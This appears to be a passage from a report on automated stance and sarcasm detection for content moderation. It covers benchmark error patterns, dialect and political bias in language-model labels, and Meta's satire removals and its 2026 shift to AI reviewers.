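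According to Albalawi and colleagues, the most widespread error was assigning a stance to posts that had none. Systems labelled news headlines, reports about regulations and rhetorical questions as "favor" or "against". The scoring encouraged this, because the official measure averaged only the F-scores for "favor" and "against". The winning system on the topic of women driving scored 0.899 by that measure but 0.665 when the average included "none". Those figures imply an F-score of only about 0.20 for "none". A platform that chose this system for its official score would put many warnings on neutral posts.

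Irony also caused many errors, particularly on the topics of women driving and the school year. Writers expressed strong opposition through lavish praise, religious blessings or mock congratulations, and smaller models trained on sentiment labels often mistook the positive words for support. Training a model to detect sarcasm as well as stance helped somewhat. The strongest general-purpose models were still clearly better than these models at irony that depended on local culture when their prompts explained how people use it.

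The organisers based this account on system outputs and the teams' own analyses. They did not systematically count each kind of error, so how often each occurs is unknown. They also suspect that sarcasm and conditional support made the topic of women driving harder to classify than the others, although it was the only one closely related to a topic in the training data. Differences in the mix of labels could also explain the result.

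### Why common remedies often fail

Niu and Zhang tested whether better instructions, more information or more time to reason would help a model with hard posts. They compared 15 methods, including the plain prompt, on 187 of the 2016 tweets with an index of at least 0.7. They excluded one method because a formatting failure made its answers unreadable, and none of the other 13 beat the plain prompt.

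| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.3% |
| Ask several times and take a vote | 58.3% |
| Add text from Wikipedia | 57.8% |
| Break the target into parts | 55.1% |
| Have the model review its answer | 50.8% |
| Add examples of similar difficulty | 49.2% |
| Add ordinary worked examples | 47.1% |
| Have several copies of the model debate | 47.1% |
| Have the copies debate from opposing cultural camps | 31.0% |

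The differences among the top scores are too small to mean much, since half a percentage point equals one tweet. The plain prompt's score is also less impressive than it looks, because about half of these tweets took no position and a system that always answered "none" would score about 50%.

Many of the methods changed how often the model assigned a stance without making it better at recognising one. In the debate between cultural camps, it labelled 105 tweets "favor", although only five were in favour of their target. A prompt that told the model to check whether a text was about the target had the opposite effect, producing "none" for 142 of 154 posts when that label was correct for only 45.5% of them. On a platform, the first change would put warnings on people who had endorsed nothing, and the second would miss falsehoods that were only hinted at.

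Such a shift can still raise a system's overall score if it offsets the model's usual bias. When Niu and Zhang used special prompts only for the harder posts in a pool of 2,899, the average F-score rose from 0.592 to 0.630. But two of those prompts lowered scores on the posts they were meant to help, which an operator who looked only at the overall score would miss.

Retrieved text can also make stance classification less accurate. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) gave eight language models passages about the target from Wikipedia or the web. The passages lowered F-scores in most cases, by up to 15.7 points for Wikipedia and 18.3 for web text. When the researchers slanted the Wikipedia text for or against the target, the largest loss was 27.9 points. The models tended to mistake the passage's stance for the author's. Telling them to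 reason step by step and not adopt the passage's position did not solve the problem, and further training reduced it but did not eliminate it.

A platform that pastes a fact-check into the prompt as background could run into the same problem. The fact-check rejects the claim, so the model may label a post that spreads the claim as rejecting it too, and the platform would miss the post. Contrastive Textual Deviation also puts a fact-checked sentence in the prompt, but it has the model compare the post with that sentence. This may be why the sentence improved its results.

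Beck and colleagues found that, on 859 of the 2016 tweets, a short description of the target corrected 114 of one model's labels but made 73 correct ones wrong. Background written for the individual tweet corrected 147 and made 120 wrong. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the same model's score on three of four datasets, by up to 9.8 points. Asking the model to judge its own first answer moved labels towards neutral, which helped on the German tweets about Covid-19 measures because most of them were neutral.

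In *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026*, Alamr, Alqaeri and Aldahlawi (2026) raised a model's score on tweets about women driving from 79.5 to 84.8 by adding eight random labelled examples, and to 89.0 by choosing examples similar to the tweet being classified. But all the examples were about women driving and came from an existing collection, and a platform dealing with a new rumour has no such collection.

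Better instructions can also help. In *MoPrO-SD*, Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues (2026) divided a stance prompt into six parts, such as the general guidelines and the definition of "against", and had a language model rewrite one part at a time. For some parts, the model used mistakes on labelled posts as a guide. The researchers tested the whole prompt after each round and kept the best version at the end. It beat the original human-written prompt in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 20 points. The final scores still ranged from 55 to 78.

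That result doesn't contradict the one for the 187 hard tweets, because Sabbaghan and colleagues measured performance on easy and hard posts together. A clear definition can correct a model that misinterprets the labels, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as what the author was replying to. Niu and Zhang therefore recommend retrieving the conversation instead of encyclopedia articles. This is probably the most promising remedy for replies, although the errors on Weibo show that a model can still misinterpret a conversation it has been given.

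### How well current models recognise sarcasm

Recent results on sarcasm depend heavily on the model. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 invented posts about academic research into praise, criticism, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. The best of the cheap models gave the expected answer for roughly 97% to 99% of all the posts. Small open models, which an operator can run on its own computers, still had trouble with sarcasm. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, gave the expected answer for only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts. Platforms have a strong reason to use the cheapest model because they process huge numbers of posts, but that model may be the one that misses sarcasm.

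The near-perfect scores cover all five categories and may overstate how easy sarcasm is to classify. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those whose category these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on, so the test excluded jokes that divided the three models. Real posts about a disputed claim include many such jokes, some of them deliberately ambiguous.

Results are also less encouraging in less widely studied languages. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four language models labelled the same Bengali social media posts. They agreed moderately well on sentiment but no better than chance on sarcasm. The models often used a default label, and if nearly every answer is "not sarcastic", agreement corrected for chance can be close to zero even though the models mostly give the same answer. The result still suggests that they did not recognise the same posts as sarcastic.

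### How often people agree

A classifier's score also depends on how well people agree about the correct labels. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Mawqif-XT* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.564 for stance and 0.526 for sarcasm on the tweets in the StanceEval test. All three annotators chose the same stance for 63% of the tweets, and at least two did for 95.6%. About two-thirds of the disagreements were over whether a tweet took a position at all, a distinction that models also have trouble with.

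Based on these figures, a single annotator would agree with the final label about 86% of the time, assuming that label followed the majority and matched one of the three annotators whenever all of them differed. The winning StanceEval entries reached 85.8% on women driving and 92.2% on the other topics, or about 90% overall. On this measure, the best systems are at least as accurate as an individual annotator, even though the estimate favours the annotator, who helped to decide the final label.

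Much higher accuracy on such tweets would therefore be hard to interpret, because a system that matched every final label would be reproducing the majority view of three annotators, which isn't necessarily what the author meant.

Agreement varies greatly between collections, partly because researchers select and define their material differently.

| Material | What people labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
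| American cable debate shows | Agreement or disagreement | 0.302 |
| Arabic tweets | Sarcasm | 0.526 |
| Arabic tweets | Stance | 0.564 |
| English tweets about vaccines | Stance | 0.778 |
| Weibo conversations | Stance | 0.83 |
| Japanese tweets | Stance | at least 0.9 |

The low figure for debate shows comes from *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025). Crowd workers often counted "mm-hm" and "yeah" as agreement, but the researchers wanted to count only real agreement with what the other speaker had said. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of those differences. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, required a kappa of at least 0.9 for every topic and discarded tweets that said too little to judge. Their labels are more reliable, but the collection leaves out some of the short, unclear posts that a moderation system has to handle. Their own system's F-score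 on this collection was 79.2, with a fourth label for irrelevant posts.

Researchers can also keep annotators' disagreement in the data instead of forcing a single answer. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of Yoruba texts, records the share of its three annotators who considered each text sarcastic. They were unanimous on 83.9% of the texts, and for the rest the share is one-third or two-thirds. Models trained on these shares can learn to be less certain about texts that divide people.

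The same approach would suit the juicer reply. Suppose two of three annotators read it as a joke and one as a sincere endorsement of carrot juice. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, while keeping the split gives a rough estimate of one in three that the author endorses the claim. If a platform considers a wrong warning four times as bad as a missed endorsement, it should add a warning only when the probability of endorsement is above 0.8, so it would leave this reply alone.

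## Error rates by dialect, reading level and language

A stance classifier can be accurate on average and still misread one group's posts much more often than others'. If the group writes only a small share of the posts, its errors barely change the overall score. Suppose 1,000 posts reject a false claim, 100 of them in a dialect, and the classifier can answer only "favor" or "against". Every error then labels a post as supporting the claim it rejects, but the dialect posts make up only a tenth of the overall score.

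| | Standard English | Dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that reject the claim | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correctly labelled "against" | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Wrongly labelled "favor" | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Share recognised | 90% | 60% | 87% |

An operator who saw only the 87% figure would not know that people who write in the dialect are four times as likely to receive a wrong warning.

### Equal opportunity difference

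The equal opportunity difference is the gap between groups in the chance that a classifier recognises a true label. For a group a and a comparison group b, it is

EO = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, b),

where y is the correct label, ŷ is the classifier's label, and 1 stands for the label under examination. In the example, that label is "against", and the difference for dialect speakers is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. A value of zero means that the classifier recognises the label equally often in both groups.

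When the only labels are "favor" and "against", the classifier labels every rejection it misses as an endorsement. A gap of −0.30 for "against" therefore means that the group's false positive rate is 30 percentage points higher than the other group's. The same calculation for "favor" shows whether the classifier misses more endorsements in one group than in the other.

The equal opportunity difference is calculated by treating the human labels as correct, but people have biases too. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes an experiment in the Netherlands, repeated in the United States, in which annotators' political ideology and knowledge affected how they judged political stances. If annotators misread a dialect in the same way as the classifier, the measure will not show these shared errors.

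### A test of dialect and reading level

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, applied this measure to five language models. Existing stance datasets did not record dialect or reading level, so they used software to add both.

To compare error rates by dialect, the researchers used tweets about Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A model from 2016 estimated how likely each tweet was to belong to each of four varieties of English, and the researchers labeled the tweet with the most likely one. They labeled 20,575 tweets as standard American English and only 339 as African American English.

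For reading level, they used posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and a separate set of tweets about Trump and Biden. They scored each text with the Flesch formula:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Readability scores of 80 or more count as easy and scores below 30 as very difficult. Of two invented posts, "Weed harms no one. Let people smoke." scores about 107 and "Prohibition of marijuana imposes unnecessary costs on taxpayers" scores about −34. Both posts support legal marijuana, so a fair classifier should be equally likely to identify the stance of each. Dubreuil and colleagues cite research linking readability on social media to socio-economic status, so a gap in accuracy between easy and difficult posts could affect socio-economic groups unequally.

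The researchers told each model to answer "favor" or "against". They then averaged the results over 1,000 random samples in which the groups had equal numbers of texts and the same mix of stances. The table shows the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

| Model | F-score on the dialect tweets | Average gap, dialect | Average gap, reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.804 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
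| GPT-3.5 | 0.787 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 | 0.711 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.693 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Falcon | 0.477 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Dubreuil and colleagues report "very little bias" related to African American English in their results section, but their abstract gives the dialect's association with opposition to Trump as an example of "significant stereotypes." That association was small and appeared in one model, FLAN-T5.

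The more cautious description fits the numbers better. If the 339 tweets were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison would involve about 56 tweets in African American English. A classifier that recognised 80% of stances in both dialects would then show an average gap of about 0.04 by chance alone, the same as GPT-3.5's gap. The other models' gaps are only slightly larger. Llama's is also hard to interpret because the model gave neither of the two permitted answers for 61% of the tweets in African American English.

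This does not show that the models treat the dialects equally. To measure a gap to within five percentage points, the researchers would have needed roughly 500 tweets per dialect for every politician and stance.

The evidence on reading level is stronger. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the text was simple, and Mistral's gap reached about −0.4. Probably only about 20 simple posts opposed marijuana, so the exact size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The size and direction of the bias also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to classify complex texts as opposing gay rights, while several models tended to classify them as supporting Obama. All five models showed little bias on abortion. A platform therefore couldn't correct the problem with one adjustment for simple or complex writing.

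### What automatic dialect labels can show

An automatic dialect label describes the wording of a text. It can show that a classifier makes more mistakes on texts with certain features, but it can't establish an author's race. Many African Americans do not write in African American English, and some people who do are not African American. The same person may also use the dialect in one post and standard English in the next.

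Mislabelling the dialect of tweets can make the gap in error rates between dialects look smaller than it is. If one in five tweets labelled as African American English were really in standard English, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as about 0.08. Differences in content can also create a misleading gap, for example if the tweets in one dialect are shorter or more sarcastic.

A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same post, one in each dialect, but the rewritten version must keep the meaning and sound natural. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) therefore compared only examples that annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable. It tested six open models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters, all larger than the open models in the stance study. When a text began in African American English, all six tended to continue it in standard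 English. The strongest trigger was negative concord, the use of several negative words to express one negation, as in "ain't nobody".

Negation matters for stance. The invented post "Ain't nobody catching no virus off no phone mast" rejects the 5G theory, but a model that treated the negatives as cancelling out could label it an endorsement. This risk is a plausible guess, because the study measured how models continue text, not how they classify stance.

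Newer models still associate African American English with bad character. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), nine of ten models linked the dialect more strongly with negative adjectives in a scenario about a neighbour, and all ten did in one about a roommate. The models came from developers in several parts of the world, so a platform can't assume that choosing a foreign model will avoid the bias. A model with these associations might still label stances correctly, and neither 2026 study repeated the stance test.

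### Emoji, Pidgin and Bangla

Communities also develop conventions that outsiders miss. In *POLITISKY24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label Bluesky users' stances towards Trump and Kamala Harris. For each user and candidate, software selected up to ten posts that seemed most relevant, and the model classified the user's overall stance from them.

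The classifier's accuracy was 81.2% on a test set of 446 users. It correctly labelled 91.4% of opposition cases and 75.7% of support cases, but only 66.8% of neutral or mixed cases. It labelled another 19.2% of the neutral or mixed cases as "favor", typically when users quoted a candidate or shared favourable news without giving an opinion. The selection step may have contributed to these errors, because it searched for posts that resembled statements of support or opposition.

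The model also missed some emoji combinations. A blue heart followed by a wave stands for a "blue wave" of Democratic victories, and a blue heart with a ballot box means "vote blue". These errors mainly affect Democratic supporters, so they could produce a gap in error rates between political groups even if the model had no political leaning.

In Nigeria, the choice of language can itself convey stance. Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, explains that switching from standard English to Nigerian Pidgin can signal sarcasm, rising emotion or solidarity. The Pidgin sentence "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation but a sarcastic complaint when said to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time.

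Achi gave three models 30 utterances with descriptions of the context. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the language variety in 33.3% of cases without guidance and in 73.3% with definitions and examples. The results give little support for Achi's argument that mistakes about the variety lead to mistakes about meaning. Even without guidance, the model correctly judged whether irony was present in 96.6% of cases and identified the speaker's intention in 86.7%. The guidance did not improve either score.

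The test is also very small. Achi, who designed the framework for a commercial media-monitoring product, was the only person who assigned the correct answers. The written contexts gave the models much more help than a moderation system usually gets. The mechanic example shows that a sarcastic Pidgin post can mislead a classifier, but the test can't show how often this happens on a platform.

*Read Between the Lines* (Lia, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 200 Bangla news articles that supported the government, criticised it or were neutral. The best model labelled 74% correctly. As in the Arabic competition, neutral texts were particularly hard to classify, with F-scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.68. The best F-score for critical articles was 0.83.

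One cause of error was the polite honorific, such as "Respected Minister", that Bangla articles often put before a leader's name. Models misclassified it as support. A moderation system with the same weakness could label a neutral report of a minister's false statement as an endorsement.

TigerLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model developed for Bangla, had an average F-score of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. The study did not include matching English articles, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language. The articles were hard for people too, and the first two annotators agreed on only 73.5% of them.

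### Political slant in stance labels

Classifiers may also treat political groups differently. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) compared how well eight models recognised left-leaning and right-leaning stances in three American collections. They found a significant difference in each collection, but which side the models recognised better varied. The paper's table and text are inconsistent on this point for two of the three collections.

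The difference may come from models answering "against" too readily, rather than from political preference. In one of the collections, the 2016 tweets, every stance the researchers counted as right-leaning was "against" something, such as abortion or Hillary Clinton, and every left-leaning stance was "for" something. A model that overused "against" would therefore seem better at recognising conservative opinions. Ng and colleagues also told the models to consider the text's political bias before choosing a label, but the gap remained.

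Changing only the party name in a statement gives clearer evidence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The models saw every statement without a party name and with each of four names inserted, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The table shows how three of the names changed the chance of each label, in percentage points.

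| Party named | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Naming the fourth party, the centre-right People's Party, made the models' labels somewhat more negative. Human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. In a second set of statements, mostly on less divisive subjects, the party names did not produce the same left–right pattern.

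Knowing a speaker's party may help a reader interpret an ambiguous sentence such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." But a moderation system that sees usernames or biographies could label the same sentence differently for two users because of their politics. It would be especially likely to mislabel people who disagree with their party's usual position.

People's names can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) replaced politicians' names in sentences in six languages and found that this changed the sentiment models predicted towards the named person. Replacing real names with invented ones can reduce the effect, but a stance classifier may need the real name to identify whom a post is about.

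Average accuracy can hide political slant as well as dialect errors. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether content was harmful while playing fictional people with extreme political views. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the models labeled content harmful more readily under some personas than others, and their labels tended to favor the persona's own side. The experiment tested moderation labels rather than stance labels, and a platform would not normally assign its classifier a political persona.

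Some researchers now combine models to limit slant. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) took a majority vote among three models from China, the European Union and the United States, because a model's own leanings may affect its labels. A vote helps only if the models lean in different directions. The left–right gap did not differ significantly among the eight older models that Ng and colleagues tested, so a vote among them might have preserved the shared error.

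### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Even a classifier with the same error rates for every group can harm one group more. Its false positive rate covers only the posts it examines. If users report one group's posts more often, or a keyword search matches more of that group's vocabulary, its members are more likely to have posts wrongly flagged.

The table assumes that each author publishes 100 acceptable posts a year, that the platform suspends anyone who receives three flags, and that errors on different posts are independent.

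| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts examined per author | 10 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Expected wrong flags per author | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of three or more wrong flags | 1% | 32% |

The classifier's error rate on examined posts is the same across groups, yet nearly a third of the authors in group B would lose their accounts for acceptable posts. An audit that compared only error rates would not reveal this difference. The platform would have to count wrong flags per author or per published post.

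Equal error rates can also be misleading when communities differ in how often they endorse a claim. If one community mostly repeats a false claim and another mostly debunks it, a far larger share of the flags on the second community's posts will be wrong, because fewer of those posts endorse the claim.

A platform could require a higher score before flagging posts from a group whose posts are wrongly flagged too often. This would also let through more of the group's false claims, which its own members are often the most likely to read. To apply the rule by dialect, the platform would have to guess each author's dialect, using the same kind of software that found only 339 tweets in African American English among nearly 21,000.

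## Satire removals and language-model reviewers at Meta

A platform's rule can depend on stance even if the company doesn't use anything it calls a stance classifier. Meta's rule on dangerous organisations and individuals covers terrorist groups, criminal gangs, mass murderers and hate organisations such as the Ku Klux Klan (KKK). Whether users may post about these groups and people depends largely on whether the users support them. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* describes enforcement by both AI and people, so either could be responsible for a wrong removal.

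### How the rule depends on stance

Meta's current *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy bars users from glorifying or supporting groups or people that Meta has designated as dangerous. Users may report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, and Meta counts mockery as condemnation.

| Position towards the group or person | Example | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| For | "Hitler did nothing wrong." | Removes the post |
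| Neutral | "Breaking News: Al-Shabab claimed responsibility for the attack in Somalia" | Allows it |
| Against | "Hitler's crimes shall never be forgotten ever" | Allows it |
| Unclear | A joke that could be sincere | Removes it by default |

The first three examples are Meta's own. Meta allows neutral posts but requires people to make their intention clear. A classifier with the usual three labels could not apply this rule, because its "none" label covers both neutral and unclear posts. For the most serious category of groups and events, Meta lists "unclear humor" among the references it may remove.

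Removing unclear posts implies a judgement about how much harm wrong removals do compared with misses. If a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a joke endorses the KKK, removing it makes sense only if wrongly removing a joke does less than 0.43 times (0.3 / 0.7) as much harm as leaving up a real endorsement. Removing unclear posts particularly affects satirists, because they often leave their real opinion unstated on purpose.

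Quotations carry a similar risk. Meta treats a direct quotation from a designated group as support unless the user reports it as news or adds a caption that condemns or neutrally discusses the group. Someone who posted a terrorist leader's words without comment, expecting followers to be horrified, would break the rule.

Meta's satire exception allows an otherwise forbidden statement if the post satirises it or attributes it to someone else to mock or criticise it. The Intercept (2023) reported in August that Meta would permit references to dangerous groups in 11 kinds of discussion, including news reporting, condemnation, satire, elections and peace agreements.

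Other parts of the rule do not depend on stance. For example, Meta bans images taken by bystanders that show the moment of a designated attack on visible victims. The Oversight Board examined posts containing footage of the March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow, which killed at least 143 people. A person had reviewed one of the posts before Meta removed it. The users were reporting on the attack, raising awareness of it or condemning it, but Meta did not apply its exceptions to such footage, so even a perfect stance classifier would not have protected the posts.

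Users also cannot look up everyone the rule covers, because Meta keeps the details of its list secret. The company argues that publishing them would create security and legal risks and help dangerous groups evade enforcement.

### The Elon Musk thread

The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* concerns an image posted on Instagram in July 2023 that showed an invented conversation on X. A fictional user claimed that the KKK "never did anything wrong to black people" and that Hitler did not hate Jews, among other inflammatory statements. A fictional Elon Musk, the owner of X, replied, "Looking into this...."

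Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous organisations. The fictional user's claims closely resemble Meta's own example of a forbidden statement, and anyone who took them for the Instagram user's opinion would have read the post as support for the KKK and Hitler. But the joke was about Musk's reply. The Instagram user told the Board that the post was meant to criticise Musk for engaging with extremists on X. In *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta agrees that placing the claims next to that reply suggests satire aimed at Musk.

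A stance classifier would need to track who is speaking. The fictional extremist supports the KKK, while the fictional Musk takes no clear position. A reader has to infer the Instagram user's opposition to the KKK from the way the user mocks Musk for taking the claims seriously. If the target were Musk, the correct label would be "against", but Meta could not use that label to decide whether the post broke a rule about the KKK.

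Meta has said only that it removed the post "upon initial review". In their accounts of the case, neither Meta nor the Board says whether software or a person made the mistake. The post had fewer than 500 views, so the removal kept few people from seeing it, but the user had a piece of political criticism taken down and had to appeal to the Board. Meta restored the post only after the Board raised the case. The Board published its decision on 7 March 2024, about eight months after the user posted the image.

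In its decision, the Board repeated two earlier recommendations. The first was to give moderators enough time, and access to Meta's local teams, to find out whether a meme is satirical. Meta reported that it had done this but published no evidence, so the Board could not verify it. The second was to explain to users how to make their intentions clear, which Meta had done only in part. Clearer instructions would probably help people who share news or quotations, but they would help satirists less, because a caption explaining the joke can spoil it.

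### A cartoon, a news report and a picture of two candidates

The Oversight Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* (2024) describes a case similar to the Musk thread. A user posted a political cartoon on Facebook about the treatment of Afghan women under the Taliban. Meta removed it under the same rule, although the cartoon opposed the Taliban, and reversed its decision after the Board brought the appeal to its attention. The Board attributes the removal to errors in "Meta's enforcement", which could refer to software or a person.

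News reports can have the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Proud Boys news article* (2024) concerns two Facebook posts that linked to a report on the criminal sentencing of members of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. Meta removed both posts and later restored them. A report on the sentencing of a group's members names the group but does not endorse it. Software that matched names would miss this difference, and a hurried reviewer could too.

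In a case from the 2024 American election, Meta removed a satirical image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for president and vice president, under its rule against bullying and harassment. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta’s handling of a satirical image* quotes the Board calling it a "non-sexualized derogatory depiction of political figures". The image was plainly hostile to the candidates, so Meta could have removed it even if a stance classifier had labelled it correctly. The main question was whether ridiculing politicians in this way counted as bullying, rather than what stance the image took.

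Meta removed the post, a piece of political satire, during an election campaign. A company spokesperson acknowledged that the removal was a mistake but did not say whether software or a person had made it. The Board published its criticism two weeks before the vote, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Oversight Board Voices 'Serious Concerns' About Election Moderation* (2024), and warned that over-enforcement could lead to the "excessive removal of political speech".

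All these cases were summary decisions, which the Board issues after Meta has admitted a mistake. They cannot show how often Meta misreads satire, because the Board selects them from users' appeals and leaves out correct decisions. They also predate Meta's large-scale use of language models in 2026, so they are not evidence against the newer systems.

### Language models take over review

Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. The announcement emphasised severe violations such as scams and illegal content. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. Meta also planned to rely less on companies such as Accenture that supplied human moderators. According to OnMSFT, a technology news site, people would still handle complex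 decisions and appeals.

Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some categories of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, expected AI to make virtually all of Meta's decisions about posts and ads. Wallace describes the 90% goal as applying only to some categories, so people may continue to review most posts in the others, which may include satire.

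In May, Meta also announced 8,000 layoffs that affected some of its platform safety teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC, an international network that campaigns on internet rights, argues that people in the Global South will suffer most from these changes. It points to Meta's past moderation failures there, when online abuse led to persecution offline.

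Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta's statement that its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations, on average across its latest tests. The statement does not give the size of the tests, the languages they covered or the kinds of violation involved.

Employees gave the Guardian a different account in November, which Dupré summarises. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee described human reviewers as "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions. Employees also said users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected, which casts doubt on how well the promised human review of appeals is working.

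The employees were anonymous, and their accounts do not include an error rate. They may also be worried about their own or their colleagues' jobs. But they could have seen failures that do not appear in Meta's overall figures, and Meta has a financial reason to present automation as a success.

### Hard cases behind the average

Both accounts could be true. The hypothetical figures in the table show how a language model could make 13% fewer mistakes than people overall and still do worse on satire. They are based on Meta reviewing 100,000 posts, of which 5,000 are hard because they involve satire, quotation or indirect wording.

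| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine posts | 95,000 | 3,800 (4%) | 2,850 (3%) |
| Hard posts | 5,000 | 1,200 (24%) | 1,500 (30%) |
| All posts | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 4,350 (4.4%) |

The model makes 650 fewer mistakes in total but 300 more on the hard posts. Most users would benefit, but satirists would lose a quarter more posts if all the extra mistakes were wrong removals of their work. Meta could also have the opposite result, with the largest improvement on hard posts, and the average would not show which it had. Recent research tests suggest strong models recognise clear sarcasm well, and such a model might have understood the Musk thread.

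An average can hide differences between languages in the same way. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing separate error rates for each language and kind of violation.

Even with a lower error rate, Meta could make more mistakes in total if it reviews more posts. It may do so because language models can review posts more cheaply than people. If the 13% figure is a reduction in mistakes per decision, making 15% more decisions would cancel the improvement (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1), and making twice as many would produce 74% more mistakes. The extra reviews could still be worthwhile if they found many dangerous posts, but more people would have to appeal against wrong removals.

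It is also unclear which mistakes Meta counted. If it counted only wrong removals, the improvement would be modest. Meta estimates its precision on Facebook at about 91%, so about 90 of every 1,000 enforcement actions are wrong, and a 13% reduction would leave about 78. If Meta also counted violations that reviewers saw but left up, wrong removals might have fallen by more than 13%, by less or not at all.

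Finding 10% more violations is also hard to interpret without knowing how many there were in total. The models would find 55 of every 100 violations if people found 50, but 88 if people found 80.

Language models may also make more uniform mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people share the same satirical cartoon and each human reviewer has a 20% chance of misreading it. If a different reviewer checks each copy and they make mistakes independently, Meta will remove about 200 copies. A model that always gives the same answer will remove either all the copies or none. Across many cartoons, the reviewers and the model could both have an average error rate of 20%, but the model would sometimes remove every copy of a cartoon. However, once Meta discovers a uniform mistake, it may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

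The comparison with human reviewers depends on who the reviewers were and how much time they had. A language model may be more accurate than a contractor who decides quickly, but less accurate than a reviewer who can ask a local team about a cartoon, which is the kind of review the Board recommended for satire. If Meta compared its models only with ordinary reviewers, the 13% figure would not show that the models are a good substitute for that kind of review.

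### The election errors of autumn 2026

Several failures during the American and Brazilian election campaigns drew attention to Meta's increased automation. Few seem to have involved stance, and Meta and the Oversight Board did not blame the language models that now review posts in their explanations. The table sorts the main incidents by cause.

| Incident | Reported cause | Was stance misread? |
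|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the No Kings account on Instagram | Network security mistook a software tool for a bot | No |
| Restrictions on President Lula's advertising accounts | Over-enforcement of fraud rules | No |
| Frozen view counts on Instagram Reels, a video feature | Technical fault in more than 100 countries | No |
| Trouble creating ads from Instagram posts | Technical fault lasting one day | No |
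| AI images of Lula blocked a day before those of his opponent | Loophole involving first names and electoral numbers | No |
| Recommendations of channels run by Lula's opponent | No explanation from Meta as of 16 October | Unknown |
| "Future prisoner" translated as "future president" | Faulty automatic translation | Yes, the translation reversed it |

No Kings is an American protest coalition opposed to President Donald Trump. On 17 October 2026, it held a day of action to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Common Cause, an American advocacy group, called the suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship".

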